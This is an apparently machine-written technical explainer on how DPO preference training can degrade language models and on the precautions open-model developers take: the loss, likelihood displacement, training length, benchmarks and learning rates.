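# How open language models guard against degradation in direct preference optimization

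## What is direct preference optimization, and how can it damage a model?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer in each pair labeled as better. Training raises the model's probability of giving the better answer relative to the worse one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first trains a separate reward model to score answers as people would, then trains the language model to earn high scores. DPO trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

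DPO takes little compute and usually raises average scores. It can also make a model's answers loop, break off, or grow longer without improving, and it can weaken the model's coding. Developers who document their models openly describe many precautions, most of which address a gap in the DPO loss itself.

### Where DPO comes in training

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Pretraining sets those probabilities from a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the base version of Llama 3.1 405B the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then continues with executive orders, gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B,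 which is the same base model with further training, names Bush, adds his dates in office and stops.

Lambert divides this further training, called post-training, by method. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates example answers. Preference fine-tuning, which includes DPO, mostly affects style and other qualities that are hard to write down as rules. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives the model problems with checkable answers and rewards correct attempts.

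*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a model family that the nonprofit institute Ai2 trained in that order: several phases of pretraining, then SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. Other developers depart from it. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's team ran SFT followed by DPO six times, collecting new preference data each round. The small model in *Limite 1B* (2026) went through distillation (training on a teacher model's outputs), a short DPO run, and then reinforcement learning interleaved with brief SFT stages. When other stages follow DPO, they can repair or mask any damage it did, so the finished model's scores are weak evidence about the DPO stage.

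DPO trains a model on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for widely used training software, gives a toy example with the prompt "The sky is", the chosen answer "blue" and the rejected answer "green". Real pairs are longer and closer in quality. For Llama 3, annotators compared answers from two different models and graded their preference on four levels, from marginally to significantly better. Meta's team used only pairs from the top two levels for DPO. According to Lambert, a strong model, rather than a person, judges the answers in most of the popular public datasets.

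### The loss and its gradient

Training lowers a number called the loss. For DPO it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma(\beta m)\right], \qquad m = \Delta_w - \Delta_l$$

where

$$\Delta_w = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}, \qquad \Delta_l = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

The prompt is x, the chosen answer is y_w (w for "win"), and the rejected answer is y_l (l for "lose"). 𝔼 is the average over the preference pairs. π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training, whose weights are θ, gives to answer y after prompt x. π_ref(y | x) is the same probability for the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model, which is usually the SFT checkpoint. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. β is a positive constant that the builder picks.

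An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so for a long answer it is a large negative number. The log-ratios Δ_w and Δ_l measure how much more or less likely each answer has become since training began. The margin, m, is the difference between them.

The DPO loss is derived from the RLHF objective, which is to maximize reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution has moved from the reference. The optimal model under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x)·exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward. Solving for r gives β times the log-ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This is why the scaled log-ratio is often called an "implicit reward". The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, puts the chance that one answer beats another at σ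 of the difference in their rewards. Substituting the expression for r into this formula cancels the prompt-only term and gives the DPO loss. In theory, β sets the penalty for moving away from the reference. A scaled margin of 2 requires a raw margin of 20 when β = 0.1, but only 4 when β = 0.5.

The gradient gives the direction of each update. In terms of the margin m, it is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(-\beta m)\left(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\right)\right]$$

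Each update pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected answer down, and the factor σ(−βm) sets how hard. The factor is 0.5 when training starts, rises toward 1 for a pair that the model has moved the wrong way, and shrinks as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this factor could make the model degenerate. But the factor never reaches zero. Widening the margin always lowers the loss a little more, so the formula sets no point at which training should stop.

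Training that pushes up the probability of the chosen answer can still leave it lower, because both answers depend on the same weights and pushing down the rejected answer can lower the chosen one too. The effect of a single update also may not predict the effect of a whole run. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, measured the two pushes separately in DPO runs. On prompts from outside the training set, the push on chosen answers at first moved the model toward its final behavior, while the push on rejected answers worked against it. Later in training, these effects reversed.

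### A falling loss and a less likely answer

Suppose the log-probabilities of one pair change like this:

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −100 | −110 |
| After training | −105 | −135 |
| Change | −5 | −25 |

At the start, the model and the reference are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693. After training, the margin is −5 − (−25) = 20. With β = 0.1, the scaled margin is 2.0, and the loss, which is the only measure that training uses, has improved to −log σ(2.0) = 0.127.

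But the chosen answer has lost 5 log units, which makes that exact string of words about 150 times less likely than before. The change per token is small. If the answer has 200 tokens, the typical probability per token has gone from about 61% to about 59%. Still, one would expect training on good answers to make them more likely. The loss doesn't show whether the chosen answer became more or less likely, since a model that had raised the chosen answer to −95 and lowered the rejected one to −125 would have the same margin and the same loss of 0.127.

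This is normal in DPO. Hugging Face's documentation notes that the margin typically grows because training makes the rejected answer less likely. Preference accuracy, which builders often watch during training, doesn't reveal the problem either. It measures the share of pairs in which the chosen answer became more likely relative to the rejected one, and *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that it can rise while both answers lose probability. The training software also logs the two answers' log-probabilities separately, so builders can check whether both are falling.

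Measured cases can be far more extreme than the invented one. Lan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, discusses a pair of answers that both correctly work out how long a printer needs for 200 pages. A reward model scores them 0.95 and 0.91. In the accompanying measurements, DPO lowered the chosen answer from −14.3 to −121.5 and the rejected one from −43.4 to −443.2. The answers barely differed in quality, but the loss still favored a wide gap between them.

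*DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the probability of chosen answers also falls on held-out test pairs. This fall may also persist. In the experiments of *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the chosen answers that lost probability in the first pass through the data kept losing it in each of the next three.

### Where the lost probability goes

The probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, so when the chosen and rejected answers both lose probability, other answers gain it. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named this effect likelihood displacement. The paper calls it benign if the probability moves to answers about as good as the chosen one, such as a paraphrase, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse answers.

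The researchers demonstrated this failure in a minimal setting with one prompt, one preference pair, and single-token answers. They trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01 on average across ten runs, while that of "Yes" rose sharply. They explain that the update moves along the difference between the model's internal vectors for the two tokens. Because "No" and "Never" share most of their meaning, the difference contains little of it, and any other token that lies in that direction becomes more likely. The same thing happened when they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a real task, refusing unsafe requests. Although the preferred answers were refusals, the model's refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. Pairs whose two answers had similar internal representations caused most of the harm, and removing them largely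 prevented it.

Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, found that probability moved instead from nearly everything else to the output the model already favored. In a DPO run on Pythia-410M, a small research model, the probability of the chosen answers fell by 11.90 log units and that of the rejected ones by 26.35, while the model's single most likely output rose by 5.85 and the rest of the distribution fell by 24.76. They trained for five or six passes through the data, more than many builders use, so the size of the effect should not carry over directly to a large model and a short run.

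Training can also shift probability to answers that appear in none of the pairs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example with three possible answers. The data contain two contradictory judgements, one preferring the first answer to the second and the other preferring the second to the first. A model can minimize the loss by splitting its probability evenly between those two answers, but also by putting almost all of it on the third, which nobody rated.

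A falling chosen probability is not always a fault. Builders often run SFT on the chosen answers before DPO, so the reference model already gives them high probability, and almost any movement away from the reference lowers it. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. As the chosen answers became less likely, quality first improved and then declined. They concluded that some decrease is necessary for improvement. They also found little or no relation between a run's quality and either its loss or its preference accuracy. I would treat a falling probability as a reason to check what the model now writes, since it doesn't show on its own whether the model got worse.

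### The damage builders watch for

Builders look for four kinds of damage. The probability of chosen answers falls, as in the worked example. Answers repeat themselves at the end or stop abruptly. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports both problems. Answer length changes, usually upward, without a matching gain in quality. The model loses skills it had before DPO, such as coding, reasoning or following exact instructions.

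Whether DPO pushes a model toward any of these problems depends largely on the preference pairs. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) describes DPO as a cure for repetition. When the pairs were built to discourage repetition, the share of repetitive outputs fell from 60% to 2% in one problem case and from 45% to zero in another, though each test had fewer than thirty cases.

### Terms for describing a run

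*WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect a model's training data, gives the settings for a typical run on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The batch size was 32, so each update, or step, averaged the gradient over 32 preference pairs. The run lasted one epoch, a single pass through the dataset. At that batch size, an epoch over 32,000 pairs would take 1,000 steps.

The learning rate scales how far each step moves the weights. In this run it was 1 × 10⁻⁶ for DPO, eighty times smaller than the 8 × 10⁻⁵ used in the SFT stage before it. Builders rarely hold the learning rate constant, and here it rose to its peak over the first tenth of training and then fell linearly. β was 5, while Llama 3 used 0.1, but β values are comparable only between losses that treat answer length the same way, and some builders divide by length.

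A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at one point in training. Developers can save several during a run, test each, and release an earlier one instead of the last. Degradation always means that a model has become worse than some checkpoint, and for DPO the natural comparison is the checkpoint it started from.

The losses a builder notices depend on the tests they use. In a chat benchmark, another model judges open-ended answers. Lan describes three common ones. MT-Bench has 80 questions, and GPT-4 grades each answer from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval 2.0 compares answers to 805 questions with GPT-4 Turbo's. Arena-Hard compares answers to 500 technical problems with those of an older GPT-4. A fixed-answer benchmark scores answers by comparing them with known answers or running automatic checks. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions, GSM8K has school arithmetic problems, and IFEval has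 instructions that a program can verify, such as a minimum word count.

DPO trains on judgements of whole answers, often made by a model much like the judge in a chat benchmark, so one would expect it to improve chat scores most. Chat scores are also easier to inflate. As Lambert notes, GPT-4 is known to favor longer answers, which is why AlpacaEval 2.0 now has a length-controlled score. A model's AlpacaEval score can therefore rise while its GSM8K score falls, and a builder who ran only the chat benchmark would see the improvement and miss the decline.

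### What a model report can show

Most public knowledge about safeguards comes from model reports, the technical documents that developers publish alongside their models. A report is good evidence that a team used a training recipe and that the resulting model reached certain scores, but much weaker evidence that any one part of the recipe helped. Showing that requires an ablation, which compares two training runs that differ only in that part.

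Llama 3's DPO stage, for example, left formatting tokens out of the loss, added a term that rewards high probability for the chosen answer, discarded pairs of similar quality and averaged the weights of several models. Meta's team reported observing that formatting tokens can cause trouble and hypothesized about the reason, but did not publish a comparison with and without those tokens in the loss. They may well have run one, since large teams run many tests they never publish, but readers cannot tell how large the effect was or whether it would hold at a different learning rate.

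*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports Ai2's sweep of SFT and DPO settings, along with benchmark scores after each training stage. Readers can use the stage-by-stage scores to check whether DPO as a whole lowered the model's score on a given benchmark. The sweep shows how sensitive the outcome was to the settings, though Ai2 ran it on earlier development checkpoints. Ai2 also found that OLMo 2 needed much higher learning rates than a recipe built for Llama 3.1, which is a reason to be cautious about copying any published setting to another model.

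Releasing code and logs goes further, because it lets outsiders run the missing comparison themselves. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) repeated an OLMo 2 DPO stage with Ai2's public code. Its configuration matched Ai2's logged run, including the 2,905 steps, except for the starting model and bookkeeping details such as file paths. Anyone who can repeat a run this way can also change one setting and see its effect.

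Academic papers do include ablations, but usually on models much smaller than the ones people use. Mouiche and Bahi measured the loss of probability on Pythia-410M, which is about a thousandth the size of Llama 3 405B, and a gap that large is common.

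## Does overfitting the preference data hurt, and how long should training run?

The DPO loss has no stopping point of its own, so the simplest safeguard is to end training early. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) describes the first DPO model to attract wide attention, a 7-billion-parameter chat model whose results seemed to show that this was unnecessary. The model ranked all of its training pairs correctly after one epoch, but its chat scores still rose after two more.

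Even so, most builders now stop after one epoch, and Ai2 reports that scores can start to fall before that epoch ends. These findings conflict less than they appear to, because some models have fit the training pairs perfectly without being damaged, while others have degraded without reaching a perfect fit.

### Zephyr's three epochs

Tunstall's team started from the base model Mistral-7B. They ran SFT on about 200,000 UltraChat conversations written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, and then DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset that many later studies reuse. UltraFeedback has 64,000 prompts, each with answers from four models and GPT-4's ratings of them. The team used the top-rated answer as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three, which made the pairs harder to tell apart than always rejecting the worst answer would have.

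The team tried one to three epochs of SFT and one to three of DPO. The best model had one epoch of SFT and three of DPO, although its training accuracy had already reached 100% after the first DPO epoch. The paper's scores for three stages of the recipe show how much the extra epochs added:

| Training after Mistral-7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 epoch of SFT | 6.64 | 85.65% |
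| 1 epoch of SFT, 1 of DPO | 7.00 | 86.07% |
| 1 epoch of SFT, 3 of DPO (released model) | 7.34 | 90.60% |

Nathan Lambert, a co-author of the paper, wrote in the Interconnects newsletter post *RLHF progress* that it isn't clear that longer SFT or DPO really changed the model, because MT-Bench differences of this size are often within the noise. The team's grid of SFT and DPO lengths supports him, since its scores all lie between about 7.0 and 7.3. He added that research labs commonly pick the highest score and move on.

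His objection is weaker against the AlpacaEval result. Three epochs of DPO scored 4.5 points higher than one, and the paper puts the uncertainty of each score at about 1 point. That uncertainty comes only from the scoring. It doesn't include variation between training runs, and the paper reports no repeat runs. Still, the extra epochs probably raised the AlpacaEval score, and they certainly didn't cause a large drop.

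Tunstall and colleagues also found that longer DPO made the model worse when SFT had run for more than one epoch. They don't explain why, so three epochs of DPO were not always safe, even in their own experiments. Skipping SFT was even worse. A model that went straight from pretraining to DPO scored 4.76 on MT-Bench and endlessly repeated chat markers at the end of its answers.

Perfect training accuracy is fairly easy to reach, because a pair counts as correct once its margin is above zero, however slightly. Every pair is new to the model in the first epoch, but by the second the model has already trained on each pair once, which may be enough to make its margin positive. After reaching 100% accuracy, a model can change only slowly, because updates weaken as margins grow. A pair whose scaled margin has reached 4 has a gradient weight about 28 times smaller than at the start.

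### Tülu 2 and the tests that Zephyr's team did not stress

Ai2 tried the recipe on larger models. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Camels in a Changing Climate*, ran three epochs of DPO on UltraFeedback with Zephyr's settings, starting from Llama 2 models that had been through Ai2's own SFT. The resulting family is called Tülu 2. They present the 70-billion-parameter version as the first stable use of DPO at that scale, and they stress that it needed a low learning rate. The scores before and after DPO were:

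| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval win rate (%) | 73.9 → 85.1 | 78.9 → 89.5 | 86.6 → 95.1 |
| MT-Bench | 6.30 → 6.27 | 6.70 → 7.00 | 7.49 → 7.89 |
| MMLU | 50.4 → 50.7 | 55.4 → 55.3 | 67.3 → 67.8 |
| GSM8K | 34.0 → 34.5 | 46.0 → 49.5 | 73.0 → 71.5 |
| Big-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 48.5 → 45.5 | 49.5 → 49.4 | 68.4 → 66.0 |
| Codex-Eval (coding) | 36.9 → 40.0 | 49.0 → 48.9 | 68.5 → 68.9 |
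| TydiQA (multilingual) | 46.4 → 44.5 | 53.2 → 39.7 | 53.6 → 35.8 |
| Average answer length on AlpacaEval | 1,248 → 1,437 | 1,034 → 1,414 | 1,011 → 1,414 |

Scores on knowledge, arithmetic and coding held roughly steady over three epochs, but they fell on TydiQA, which asks questions in several languages about a passage that contains the answer. The 70B model lost a third of its TydiQA score, enough to lower its average over the paper's seven benchmarks from 73.8 to 72.1 despite the jump on AlpacaEval.

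Ivison and colleagues point out that their SFT and DPO data were mostly in English, so DPO probably moved the model further away from other languages. Consistent with this, SFT had already cut the 70B model's TydiQA score from 62.6 to 53.6. Longer answers may also have contributed, because TydiQA scores an answer by its word overlap with a reference, so extra words can lower the score even when the answer is right. DPO lengthened the AlpacaEval answers by 15% at 7B, 37% at 13B and 40% at 70B, and the TydiQA losses increased in the same order, at 1.9, 13.5 and 17.8 points. However, three models are too few to confirm that length contributed, and nobody measured the length of the TydiQA answers.

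The paper gives scores only for the start and end of DPO. Lambert, who also worked on this model, reported some of the results in between in Interconnects. The 70B model's AlpacaEval win rate rose by 5 points in the first epoch and by another 4 in the second. The third epoch was "marginally higher", and the team kept it "for mostly vibes reasons". There are no epoch-by-epoch scores for TydiQA, so it is unclear whether a shorter run would have avoided the drop there.

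The learning-rate schedule could explain why Zephyr barely improved in its third epoch, so the plateau doesn't necessarily show that the model had learned all it could from the data. The learning rate rose over the first tenth of the run and then fell linearly. If it ended at zero, as is usual, the three epochs accounted for about 51%, 37% and 12% of the run's total learning rate. That schedule alone would produce roughly the gains observed, which were 5 points, 4 points and almost nothing.

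Another problem is that GPT-4, which scores both chat benchmarks, had also rated the answers in UltraFeedback. Lambert described this as a possible form of contamination that is hard to measure. A model that fits GPT-4's preferences more closely will tend to get higher scores from GPT-4, whether or not people would like its answers more. Zephyr's result is therefore good evidence only that overfitting didn't hurt the model's scores from the judge that had labeled its training data.

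### From three epochs to one

Three epochs remained common for some time. Ai2 used the Tülu 2 settings, including the three epochs, for its first *OLMo* (2024) model. By the end of that year, *Tulu 3* (2024) listed a single epoch for both its 8B and 70B models. *SmolTulu* (2024) adapted that recipe to a smaller model and kept the single epoch. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a comparison of preference datasets, lists DPO settings for eight models, with one epoch for seven of them and two for SmolLM2-1.7B.

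A shared setting isn't evidence that the setting is best. Between Tülu 2 and Tülu 3, Ai2 also changed the preference data and switched to length-normalized DPO, so comparing the two models can't isolate the effect of the number of epochs. Researchers also have less reason to test a setting once it becomes the default. In experiments on 21 preference datasets, *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) tuned the learning rate and β for DPO but varied the number of epochs only for SFT. Researchers rarely publish unsuccessful runs, either. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) criticizes published accounts of training because they "only show what worked".

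### Olmo 3 and the size of the dataset

*Olmo 3* has more direct evidence on when to stop training. Ai2 kept the single epoch and tuned the number of preference pairs instead. Because each pair appears only once, a smaller dataset means a shorter run.

In the experiment behind this choice, the team trained on varying amounts of "delta-learning" pairs. A large model, Qwen3 32B, wrote the chosen answer in each pair, and a very small one, Qwen3 0.6B, wrote the rejected answer. Scores on AlpacaEval and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, improved up to about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs. Beyond that, more data lowered the scores or left them unchanged. The score on AIME 2024, a competition mathematics exam, peaked later and was still rising when the other two had begun to drop. Initial experiments with pairs judged by a GPT model showed similar trends.

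A one-epoch run uses each pair only once, so memorized pairs can't explain the decline. The model got worse at some tasks even though it kept seeing new examples of the same kind of preference. Researchers often call this over-optimization, meaning that the model moves so far toward what the preferences favor that it also learns traits other than the quality they were supposed to represent.

One possibility is that the model learns to write longer answers. Large models write longer answers than small ones, and in a fifth of the delta-learning pairs the chosen answer was at least 564 tokens longer. Ai2 notes that training on such pairs has this effect, and that longer answers help on mathematics tests such as AIME. This would explain why AIME scores peak later than AlpacaEval scores, but it doesn't obviously explain the decline on ZebraLogic.

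Ai2's final runs used more than 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, so that range is not a general limit. The 7B Think model used 150,000 pairs, the 32B Think model 200,000 and the 7B Instruct model about 260,000. The Instruct data mixed delta-learning pairs with GPT-judged ones and multi-turn conversations, and the team swept the learning rate along with the dataset size. The best amount of data evidently depends on the kind of data and the size of each update. Ai2 picked the final setting from benchmark results and hands-on checks.

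Olmo 3 7B Instruct shows little sign of broad damage after DPO on 260,000 preference pairs. Training raised its AlpacaEval score from 21.8 to 43.3, ZebraLogic from 18.0 to 28.4, and AIME 2024 from 6.7 to 23.5. Its scores fell slightly on two coding tests, from 20.0 to 18.8 on LiveCodeBench and from 56.5 to 55.9 on MBPP+.

An epoch, then, is a poor unit for comparing how long different builders train:

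| Model | Pairs in the dataset | Epochs | Pairs processed | Pairs per step | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 64,000 | 3 | 192,000 | 32 | about 6,000 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 150,000 | 1 | 150,000 | 128 | about 1,170 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 200,000 | 1 | 200,000 | 128 | about 1,560 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 260,000 | 1 | 260,000 | 128 | about 2,030 |

Olmo 3 7B Instruct processed more pairs in its one epoch than Zephyr did in three, though in a third as many steps. Moving to a single epoch therefore didn't always mean less training. In this case it meant replacing repeated pairs with new ones. The number of steps in an epoch can also vary several-fold on the same data. One-epoch runs on UltraFeedback took about 469 steps in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026), while each of Zephyr's epochs took about 2,000. The paper evaluated a checkpoint every 48 steps, the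 kind of schedule needed to find a peak that falls within an epoch.

### What happens in longer runs

Several studies have varied the number of epochs, and their conclusions depend on what they measured. The case for stopping after one epoch looks strongest when models are tested on ranking responses in new preference pairs, where overfitting in the strict sense should show up.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) reports that in most of its five-epoch runs on two small models, GPT-2 and Pythia 2.8B, the loss on held-out pairs was lowest after the first epoch. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) compares one and two epochs of ordinary DPO, training Llama 3.2 3B on UltraFeedback. The second epoch lowered accuracy on held-out pairs from 71.15% to 68.36%. It also lowered the score on RewardBench, a public test of how well a model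 ranks answers, from 75.46 to 73.33.

More epochs don't always have this effect. *LLMAdBench* (2026) reports on a Qwen3-8B model that learned to predict which of two chatbot answers containing advertisements people would prefer. With unlabeled advertisements, its accuracy on new questions rose from 36.5% before DPO to 46.6% after one epoch and 54.4% after two, then stayed between 55% and 56% through the fifth. With labeled advertisements, accuracy leveled off at about 50%. These tests cover only the task the model had trained on, so they would not have detected a loss of coding skill or broken answers on other tasks.

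However, the checkpoint that ranks answers best may not write the best answers. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) give the clearest demonstration in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. They ran DPO on UltraFeedback from several SFT checkpoints, including Tülu 3 8B and two Mistral-based models, one of them from the Zephyr project. After every epoch, Llama-3-70B-Instruct compared the new model's answers to the AlpacaEval 2 prompts with the starting model's.

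With every starting model, the win rate rose for the first few epochs and then dropped sharply. Checkpoints with a higher loss on held-out pairs often produced better answers, so stopping at the lowest loss meant stopping too soon. This weakens the argument, based on validation loss, for training for only one epoch. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues had also found that a run's loss is a poor indicator of the quality of its answers.

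Barla and colleagues were proposing a rival to DPO, so they had a reason to run the baseline until it failed, and they used only one random seed. Still, their results fit Zephyr's better than one might expect. If quality rises for a few epochs before it falls, a team that stops after three epochs can easily see only the rise.

*RainbowPO* (2024), which combines several modifications of DPO, also reports that three epochs of training score best on AlpacaEval, with slightly lower scores for longer runs. But the comparison favors three epochs because the researchers had tuned the other settings for runs of that length. A fair test would tune the learning rate separately for each number of epochs, which few studies have the resources to do.

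Some long runs collapse instead of declining gradually. *GroupDPO* (2026) starts from the SFT checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B and trains on groups of answers instead of single pairs. One version scored 74.2 on the mathematics test MATH500 at step 200, but at step 1,139 it scored zero on that test and five other mathematics tests. The zeros suggest that the model had stopped producing usable answers. With an added NLL term and the same β, the MATH500 score fell only from 87.4 at step 500 to 85.8 at step 1,139.

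The loss function can also affect how many epochs a model can train for before it degrades. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) reports training with ordinary DPO for three epochs in two of its three set-ups. SimPO, a variant with no reference model, collapsed after three epochs at a small β, so the researchers trained with it for only one.

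Preference accuracy is a poor warning of such failures. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) tested 16 combinations of β, learning rate and number of steps on simulated customer-service tasks. One combination improved the model in airline, retail and banking tasks, while another overfit and its banking score fell to 0.01. Checking whether the chosen answers had become more or less likely than under the reference model was simpler than using the margin or accuracy, and better at telling good runs from bad ones.

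### How far the reports really conflict

Zephyr's team found that chat scores did not suffer when training accuracy reached 100%, while Ai2 saw harm even when it repeated no preference pairs. These findings are compatible, and together they rule out training accuracy as a stopping rule, because it can reach 100% before training should stop or stay well below 100% while other skills decline.

The choice of benchmark explains much of the remaining disagreement. Zephyr's claim of no harm rests on two chat benchmarks. The paper's fixed-answer tests compare Zephyr only with other developers' models, not with its own SFT checkpoint, so they would not have shown a loss like the one Tülu 2 suffered on TydiQA. In Ai2's experiment, however, AlpacaEval peaked early while scores on a mathematics exam kept improving, so longer training doesn't always raise chat scores at the expense of others. The version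 of AlpacaEval also matters, because Zephyr and Tülu 2 used the original, which doesn't correct for long answers, while Ai2's main results for Olmo 3 use the length-controlled score. Some of Zephyr's gain in its later epochs may have come from longer answers.

The starting checkpoint matters too, although the evidence is thin. Zephyr's exception depends on how long SFT ran. Zephyr and the 7B Tülu 2 model had almost identical DPO settings and the same source of preference data, but Zephyr's AlpacaEval answers were nearly twice as long (2,721 against 1,437). The two models differed in both base model and SFT data, and nobody has separated the effects.

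The learning rate also affects how long training should run. Barla's team used a rate 20 times Zephyr's, but the two aren't directly comparable because Barla's team trained with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and usually calls for higher rates. Still, a higher effective rate would make a run peak sooner, so a run that peaks after three epochs at one learning rate could peak within the first epoch at a higher one. For this reason, Ai2 swept dataset size and learning rate together, treating both as controls on the total amount of optimization.

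The least tested question is whether training on repeated preference pairs does more harm than training on new ones. An experiment could train one copy of an SFT checkpoint for three epochs on 60,000 pairs and another for one epoch on 180,000 pairs from the same source, with the same number of steps and the same learning-rate schedule. Neither Zephyr's team nor Ai2 reports such a comparison. A single epoch is still a sensible default for developers with plenty of pairs, because new pairs carry more information than repeated ones. Developers with only a few thousand pairs have no strong reason to avoid a second epoch, provided they evaluate the model on more than chat.

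## How low should the learning rate be, and how does it interact with β?

A short run can still damage a model if each step is too large. Most open developers therefore use a much lower learning rate for DPO than for SFT, usually between 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 1 × 10⁻⁶ when they train on a fixed set of pairs, though Llama 3 is the clear exception.

Low learning rates are better supported than many other DPO precautions because several teams have published sweeps. The best rate in these sweeps varies with the model, the preference data and the run length, so a published rate is only a starting point.

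### The rates that developers report

The newest recipe in the comparison below is in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the Swiss models Apertus 1.5 8B and 70B. The 8B model went through only online DPO, which builds new preference pairs from the model's own answers during training. The 70B model went through offline DPO on a fixed dataset and then online DPO.

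| Model | DPO loss | β | Pairs per step | DPO learning rate | SFT learning rate | SFT rate ÷ DPO rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | Standard | 0.1 | 32 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 40 |
| Llama 3 405B | Standard, plus NLL term | 0.1 | Not given | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Length-normalized | 5 | 128 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 10 |
| Tülu 3 70B | Length-normalized | 5 | 128 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 10 |
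| SmolTulu 1.7B, version 1130 | Length-normalized | 5 | 12 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 9 × 10⁻⁵ | 113 |
| SmolTulu 1.7B, version 1207 | Length-normalized | 5 | 32 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 6 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B, online | Standard | 0.1 | 256 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 12 |
| Apertus 1.5 70B, offline | Length-normalized | 25 | 128 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 10 |
| Apertus 1.5 70B, online | Standard | 0.1 | 512 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 |

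Except in Llama 3, the SFT learning rate is between 4 and 113 times the DPO rate, and a factor of about ten is common. A plausible reason is that the SFT loss levels off as the model learns to imitate its examples, whereas the DPO loss has no natural stopping point.

Llama 3's learning rate is far higher than the others, at 20 times Zephyr's and 50 times that of Tülu 3 70B, even though developers usually lower the rate for larger models. Meta's report doesn't compare it with lower rates, so readers can't tell whether a lower one would have worked as well. Other parts of the recipe, such as the NLL term and the removal of pairs with similar answers, may have made large steps safer, so copying the rate without the rest of the recipe would be a considerable risk.

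Learning rates are also hard to compare when batch sizes differ, because a smaller batch means more steps over the same data. *SmolTulu* argues that small models need larger updates per example. Its ratio of learning rate to batch size was 17 times that of Tülu 3 8B in version 1130 and four times in version 1207. After DPO, version 1130 scored higher on GSM8K (51.6 against 44.7) and IFEval (67.7 against 56.6), while version 1207 scored higher on the science exam ARC (57.1 against 51.5).

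Most of these gaps already existed before DPO, because the two versions' SFT rates differed 29-fold. DPO added 2.6 points on GSM8K and 6.7 on IFEval to version 1130, and 1.9 and 8.8 to version 1207. The lower ratio did not always cause less degradation. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, version 1207, which had the lower ratio, lost 3.3 points during DPO, while version 1130 lost only 0.4. The experiment is weak evidence for a high DPO rate, because the SFT rate explains most of the difference between the versions.

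### Why β also changes the size of an update

Besides holding the model to the reference, β multiplies the gradient, in which a pair with margin m has the weight

$$w(m) = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$$

At the start of training, m = 0, so the weight is β/2. In plain gradient descent, each step is the learning rate times the gradient, so halving β halves the first step, just as halving the learning rate would.

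The balance changes as the margin grows:

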